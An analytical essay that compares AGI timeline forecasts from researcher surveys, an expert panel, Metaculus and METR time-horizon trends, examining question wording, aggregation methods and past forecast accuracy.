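The 2047 date comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the summer of 2022, the group wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 people (17%) took part. In October 2023, it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) took part. A 2016 survey had asked nearly the same questions.

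| Median year for | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (every task) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions another round in 2024 but lists its results as "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

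The median forecast for machine intelligence fell by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. AI got much better in that time, but it had also got much better from 2016 to 2022, when GPT-3 came out and the median moved by only one year. The four added venues don't explain the drop, because authors from the original two conferences gave very similar answers. Researchers seem to have reacted mainly to ChatGPT, which was released between the two surveys and quickly became widely used. If the events of about one year can move the forecast this far, the 2060 figure can't have had much evidence behind it, and the 2047 figure may not either.

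Experts were already naming dates near mid-century in 2012 and 2013. In a survey from those years, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents thought the odds of high-level machine intelligence would reach even somewhere between 2040 and 2050. They may have been right, or people may name mid-century when they only mean that it will happen eventually but not soon.

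The format of the question affected the forecasts about as much as the year in which ChatGPT was released. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance of machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the median date was 2040 with the first format and 2057 with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

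It is also not a typical respondent's answer, because Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. This method gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the early years. If one respondent in ten had been certain of machine intelligence by 2027 and the rest had given it no chance, the average would have been 10%, which is also the survey's actual figure for that year. The median respondent was much more cautious, at least on a related question, giving only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

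### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecast date for every occupation is so much later than the one for every task. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines are better at every task. But the question's instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems unlikely to account for a gap of seventy years.

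The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before dating the automation of all labour, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about the jobs that are hardest to automate will probably give a later date than somebody who has only read the words "every task". If so, the later answer may be the more considered one, and people with long timelines could fairly say that respondents gave 2047 only because nobody made them think about the hard cases.

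One could equally reply that focusing on a single hard case gives it too much weight. The survey can't settle this, but it does show that most respondents had no firm date in mind, because the forecast for when machines will outdo us at everything moved by seventy years when the question changed from tasks to jobs. Only 7.6% reported having thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly by asking respondents how far their own research area had already come towards human level. Projecting that rate of progress forward gave a median of 19 more years, or about 2042.

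Depending on how the question is worded, the median forecast from the same population in the same month is 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 or 2116. Anyone who quotes only one of these dates is therefore also choosing a wording.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a more deliberate exercise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, describes monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The eighth wave included the AGI question.

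The experts' 2050 assumes arrival before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. To find the median without that assumption, let F(t) be the chance of arrival by year t, given arrival before 2100. The overall chance is 0.8 × F(t), which reaches 50% when

F(t) = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%.

The experts put F at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points gives

t = 2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 2057.5.

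That is where the unconditional median of about 2057 comes from. The superforecasters' median moves from 2047 to about 2054 if their answers have the same spread as the experts'.

This shortcut is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving this century, with conditional medians of 2035, 2050 and 2080 respectively. Their unconditional medians would be about 2036, 2057 and 2100, and the middle one matches the shortcut's result. If instead the 95% expert says 2080, the 80% expert says 2035 and the 50% expert says 2050, the group medians are still 80% and 2050, but the middle unconditional median is just after 2080. In practice, people who doubt that AGI will come at all probably also expect it late, as in the first case, so 2057 is a sensible guess.

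### What the panel's question measures

Strictly speaking, the panellists forecast their colleagues' verdict. An earlier wave asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the mistake, and the institute had corrected its wording by early December 2025.

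The AGI question avoids that error by asking directly for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree AGI exists. But that majority could easily form some years after AGI arrives. Nobody is going to test a system against the top tenth of professionals in hundreds of occupations, so panellists will have to rely on impressions, and people already disagree about whether today's models count as AGI. The 20% chance of no majority by 2100 also includes futures in which AGI exists but the panel still disagrees about it. For both reasons, 2057 is probably a little late as an estimate of when the panel expects AGI itself.

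The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary differs between its main text and a footnote. The footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill than the 90th percentile in the main text, but on a smaller share of tasks.

The cost limit, five times the price of human labour, matters less. Suppose the first system that can do all the work costs fifty times as much as a person. If running costs then fall threefold a year, as the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has, they drop below the limit in just over two years.

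Coverage matters more, because a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by years. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank as a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is higher than the panel's figure of a little over 20% for AGI by the same date, though the comparison is loose because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Many panellists apparently think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, so a forecast of AGI around 2050 doesn't mean they expect little change before then.

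The panel's unconditional median is ten years later than the researchers' 2047. This is surprising because the panel answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress, and its question looks easier on balance. The researchers were forecasting high-level machine intelligence, which covers physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, and requires machines to do it more cheaply than people. The panel's question leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and permits a much higher price. It is stricter in requiring better-than-average skill and a product on sale.

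Part of the reason may be that the panel includes economists and other people who don't build AI. The word "occupation" may also have contributed, since the researchers too gave much later dates when the question used it. If so, the panel's 2050 is more comparable to the researchers' 2116 than to their 2047, and the apparent agreement between the two best-known expert forecasts is partly a coincidence.

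### Would the panel say the same today?

The wave closed on 11 May 2026, before the results of that summer and autumn, including the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reports. Three days before it closed, a new model had already come within half an hour of the experts' median forecast for the longest software task AI would complete by the end of the year.

Those results would probably change the panel's forecasts, but perhaps not by much. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 both in the summer of 2025 and in this wave. Over those nine months, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of everyone who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These changes are small for a period in which AI was improving quickly, and much smaller than the researchers'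 thirteen-year jump.

The panel also gave a forecast for software tasks that suggests the change would be small. It predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The typical expert therefore already expected AI to do a full day's programming within four years, and still put AGI twenty years after that. If the first milestone arrives three years early and the expert keeps the same gap, the conditional median moves only from 2050 to 2047. For its forecast to move to the early 2030s, the panel would have to believe that the gap itself is short, and faster progress on software tasks is only indirect evidence of that.

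### Prediction platforms

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can take part, are far earlier. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI" system, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. Even the upper quartile is earlier than the expert panel's lower quartile.

The definition explains some of this. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test against expert questioners and a robot that can assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours complains that these are too strict in one respect and too lax in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most office work but fail to assemble the model car. A system could also meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them requires long projects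 or new scientific ideas.

The platform's forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. Its median for "weakly general" AI, an easier threshold that doesn't require robotics, was September 2027. A separate question gave a median of 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Together, these imply superintelligence in January 2030, ten months *before* the median for general AI. Adding medians is never exact, far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, and the model car requirement may again explain some of the discrepancy. Even so, the forecasts are too rough to rely on heavily for the month, or even the year.

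The forecast has also moved a lot. In 2020 the median was around fifty years away. 80,000 Hours reports that it had fallen to 2031 by December 2024, and early in 2025 Metaculus showed April 2030. By October 2025 the median had risen to 2033, and it returned to 2030 within the following year. 80,000 Hours found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its timelines in recent years. The 2025 reversal is a reason for caution about assuming that the expert panel's date will keep falling as well, because forecasters who could reliably predict the direction of their next revision ought to make it now.

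### Who answers

Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked, even when the definition of general AI is fixed. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered the Metaculus question about general AI, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast of Metaculus's own users in 2023 was a 50% chance by 2039. ChatGPT may explain some of the difference, but 80,000 Hours also thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

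Forecasters' knowledge of AI is hard to separate from their stake in it. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and people who work on it see things that others don't. In January 2025, the leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years. They have the best view of unreleased systems, but they also have a reason to impress investors. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. We can't tell from these interviews whether the lab researchers know more or joined the labs because they already believed in it.

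AI Impacts has worked harder than most to keep this kind of selection out of its survey. It wrote to every author it could find at the six venues, paid people to respond, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Some selection remains, in both directions. People who work on AI safety are probably keener to take part, though at most about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. A few researchers refuse because they dislike the subject. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and they expect machine intelligence earlier than others do, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

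AI Impacts also checked whether worried people had inflated the survey's estimate of the risk of human extinction. The median among respondents who had given the subject little thought was the same 5%, which suggests that worried people had not raised the figure. But respondents who have thought little about the subject are less reliable on arrival dates, and a survey that avoids enthusiasts will include many of them.

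Surveys can establish the spread of informed opinion. They are good evidence that AGI before 2035 is not a fringe view, and that plenty of experts think it will take much longer. 80,000 Hours compares this to boarding a plane when 30% of the experts say it will explode and 70% say it won't. The lack of consensus would not be a reason to ignore the danger. That seems right as a reason to prepare, provided the 30% have examined the plane. But the split is little help in judging whether the true chance is 30% or 3%, because counting opinions doesn't measure how good the reasons behind them are. A thousand respondents also provide fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence when they have all read the same news and tried the same chatbot.

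One way to judge the groups is by their shorter-range forecasts whose dates have already passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts for the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

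## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Todd had reasons to hope for this result. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for hype. He also chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own, because he belongs to the expert panel whose median for AGI is 2050. But some of the same numbers appear on other published pages, so we can check much of his case.

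| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
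| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes expert forecasts for the benchmark, and AI passed the level they gave for 2030 more than three years early. Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was also far too low.

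The programming miss is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set was small. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the expert medians and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. According to a note under the post, the test set had only fifteen problems, so the model solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems and much harder to attribute to luck. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

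Todd writes that most people expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports slightly higher median forecasts from experts and superforecasters, which no measured model had quite reached by 8 May. But the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the panel expected it to slightly more than double by December, and it doubled within three weeks.

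The misses on work and revenue are smaller, but they matter more for AGI because both measures depend on whether people find AI useful enough to use and pay for. Todd's own forecast that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may turn out too high.

Todd says his benchmark forecasts were too slow partly because he underestimated exponential growth. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects only two more points in the next interval will soon be forecasting scores that are far too low. Todd also set his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and the faster one continued.

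### Which groups came closest

Todd ranks the general public and the superforecasters joint last, behind the AI experts. He found company leaders a little too optimistic and suggests reading "six months" in their forecasts as six to eighteen months.

The order of experts and superforecasters is the weakest part of this ranking. On software tasks, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022 that had been resolved by mid-2025, although these also covered subjects such as climate change and pandemics. On three older AI benchmarks, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress.

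Superforecasters' change of view on AGI itself is more telling than their rank. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the answers they gave just after the 2022 tournament, around the time ChatGPT came out. Their median was a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply substitute for human labour or change the world as much as that would. The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047. The definitions and some of the forecasters differ between the two surveys. The 2022 answers also weren't very coherent, since more superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within fifty years than gave it even odds by 2070. Still, the group's probability tripled in under four years, for a deadline 23 years earlier, so they can't have had much reason for their first estimate.

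The scenario *AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts, though it erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By July they put it at about 75%. At the 65% pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen just over three years after it. The February estimate rises from 65% to 75% if each prediction is counted separately instead of being grouped by type.

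AI 2027 overestimated progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Its revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion, while the scenario had forecast $38 billion for the largest company.

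### The mathematics forecast for 2054

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by the time of the survey.

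Twenty-one months later, AI solved another. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a fluid flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations of fluid motion "blow up", in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) judged it the most important proof by an AI up to then, by a significant margin.

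Even OpenAI's researchers were surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, running up to 10,000 copies at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher there. He and his colleagues had access to the model and were forecasting only a few days ahead.

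Credit for this proof is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the insight can be credited to the model, but it does little to support the 2054 forecast, because other results followed quickly.

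On 6 October OpenAI released proofs for 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. They very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

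Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes equations on the same day as the Riemann proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays an account that the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance from Alpöge, whereas most of the October proofs took a single prompt.

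If a median is thirty years away and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of the event within 21 months is about 4%. So the researchers did not call it impossible, but they would have to have been very unlucky for their forecast to have been sound. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

The panel's experts did better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. At a constant hazard rate, this implies a 50% chance by about 2037. That is earlier than the other survey's 2054 partly because substantial help is an easier standard than a solution. But the experts who give 2050 for AGI were wrong about mathematics by about a decade, so it would be unfair to attribute the other survey's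 error of nearly three decades to them.

A few people did predict it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in July 2025 that AI would soon do this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do the same at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took his forecast for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that it now looks conservative.

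### Forecasts that were too early

People have been making the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon, for much longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Chess took nearly forty years, and the theorem may have taken nearly seventy, depending on what counts as important. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, a forecast of AGI by 1985.

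More recent optimists have done badly too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that records prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outdo them. The deadline passed in 2021.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
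- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The fifth, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Five predictions is a very small sample, and a site that looks for loud claims will find many bad ones. Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also treats one that comes true six months late the same as one that never does. This is how Todd can call company leaders only slightly too optimistic while the Ledger marks nearly all their predictions wrong.

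Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the most useful case for judging AGI forecasts. He predicted the future of the profession from one part of it, reading scans, where AI was improving quickly and measurably. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scan to do and take responsibility for the result. The panel's definition of AGI covers 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation, so anyone who uses test scores to argue for an early date should explain why they aren't making the same mistake.

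Cautious forecasters have also been right about the economy. Todd acknowledges that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October proofs, but he thinks that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics leads to practical progress.

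Surveys of AI researchers contradict the old joke that AGI is always thirty years away. In 2016, their median forecast for machines that can do every task was 45 years ahead. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the first report on the next round, put it 37 years ahead. By 2023 it was 24 years ahead, so the expected wait had shrunk by 21 years in seven.

The joke fits other forecasts better. Cotra's 2020 median was about thirty years away, the 2026 panel's is 31 years away once we include the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and the researchers' date for a Millennium Prize Problem was also thirty years away. If forecasters often use "thirty years", like "mid-century", to mean only "eventually", their dates can be far off in either direction. Thirty years was much too early for anyone in the 1960s who expected AGI by the 1990s, and much too late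 for mathematics.

### From mathematics to AGI

The misses of 2025 and 2026 have two obvious explanations. Forecasters with late medians may underestimate AI in general, or they may underestimate it only on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Checkable tasks are easier to train on because the system can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. We would expect AI to beat forecasts in mathematics under either explanation, so the large miss there is weak evidence for choosing between them.

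Experience in 2025 favoured the narrower explanation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many people in the industry had expected models trained on mathematics and code to improve at messier work too. As the year went on, they saw that the models had become much better at mathematics, logic and coding but had not made a similar jump elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found experts divided over whether the gains would spread.

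Mathematics also rewards success differently from most jobs. A mathematician can discard a thousand failed proofs and publish the one that works. In the October project, OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems it received. That is an astonishing result in mathematics, but an accountant who got 6% of the accounts right would soon be fired. Failures in mathematics do little harm when a computer can spot them, but in many offices nobody notices a mistake until it has done damage.

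AI progress also extends beyond easily checked tasks. Predicting elections, wars and prices takes judgement about a messy world, and the answers arrive only after the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who had judged AI uncompetitive only a year earlier.

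People who simply extended the trend did well here. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) says they had long expected AI to beat the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026 superforecasters gave a slightly later median date, 2028, for AI to beat them on the same benchmark. It also objects that the institute's summary misrepresents the full study. Forecasting questions eventually have clear answers, so this case supports the broader explanation only in part.

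The remaining evidence is mixed. Forecasters underestimated revenue and the share of work that AI assists, but mostly by less than a factor of two. They were about right on GDP and jobs, and the AI Futures group overestimated how much AI speeds up research. SWE-bench doesn't fit the narrow explanation either, because computers can check its answers and AI still scored below the forecast.

A panel member who treats the revenue and work figures as the best guide might conclude that AI is progressing one and a half to two times as fast as they had assumed. The 24 years to 2050 would then shrink to between 12 and 16, moving their median to between 2038 and 2042. That is a large change, but the new median is still at least a decade later than the AI Futures group's date. The calculation also assumes that the panel chose 2050 by estimating how fast AI is progressing. Members who chose it because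 they think AI lacks something essential have less reason to change their date, since faster progress on what AI can already learn to do doesn't supply what is missing.

Individual forecasts would be a better test than group medians. Panellists disagree widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this and see what else they believe. If those people put AGI in the 2030s while the least accurate put it after 2060, the case against 2050 would be much stronger. If their dates for AGI are similar to everyone else's, skill at forecasting benchmarks probably has little to do with skill at forecasting AGI.

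## Extrapolating measured abilities

Trend extrapolation relies less on intuition about the date. A forecaster measures how fast AI is improving and projects that trend forward to estimate when it will reach a chosen threshold. Most benchmarks are unsuitable for this because their scores stop at 100%. AI has already reached 94% on FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, avoids this problem by measuring how long a task a model can complete, since tasks can always get longer.

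### How a time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a skilled person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer scores every answer.

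People with relevant skills attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four people per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which stops one very slow attempt from dominating, and calls the result the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

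A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and in 2025 it was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth in the plot is therefore a finding, not an assumption.

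*David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that on tasks like METR's, the model succeeds about half the time when a skilled person would need that long. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for nearly five hours, because METR ignores how long the AI takes, or that the model can do whatever a person does in five hours.

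### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. Kwa and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They extended the trend and expected AI to become able to handle month-long software tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

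A seven-month doubling time now looks slow. It would have given a horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026. That month, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks around September 2027, more than a year before the early end of the original range.

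The speed-up was gradual. In August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. As a rough check on the 135-day figure, growth from 50 minutes to 27 hours in twenty months is five doublings, or one every four months.

However, this check compares two different sets of tasks, and the level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, describes how noisy the estimates had become by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the tasks. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. In March she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anybody could measure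 it.

METR's November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast she abandoned. That doesn't prove the first forecast right, because she was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones and METR had made harder ones. But if the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early March, it would have reached about 60 hours by late November. The change of tasks and the noise in the March estimate therefore account for a difference of more than a factor of two. At the current pace, the horizon grows by that factor in about four months, which is small compared with the gap between 2030 and 2050.

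### Whether progress has accelerated

Progress has also sped up on measures other than time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index from the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The ECI makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula as

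expected score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. With enough models taking overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can work backwards from the scores to the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best.

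Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only and checked how well the curve predicted the scores of models released over the following months. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line predicted poorly, and the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than ordinary models.

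Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It suggests one possible explanation is that AI companies have not trained models specifically for those conditions. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up at all.

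A pair of straight lines also implies different future progress from a curve that keeps getting steeper. If the new training method moved progress onto a faster line, the doubling time should stay near its present value until something else changes. If progress is still accelerating, a forecast that assumes a 3.6-month doubling time is already too slow. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data can't yet show which is right. Progress could keep accelerating if AI speeds up AI research, which METR assesses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

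### Continuing the line to 2050

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

A 2,000-hour task would take one person about a working year. Reaching that length from 27 hours requires 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months at the current rate. A 200,000-hour task, which would occupy a team of twenty for five years, is 12.9 doublings away, or just under four years at the same rate. For that task to remain out of reach until 2050, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about 22 months, six times its current value and three times the average from 2019 to 2025.

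| Growth from 27 hours in November 2026 | 2,000 hours | 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| Doubling every 7 months | mid-2030 | mid-2034 |
| Doubling every 7 months until the end of 2030, then every 28 months | mid-2030 | 2044 |
| Doubling every 22 months throughout | 2038 | 2050 |

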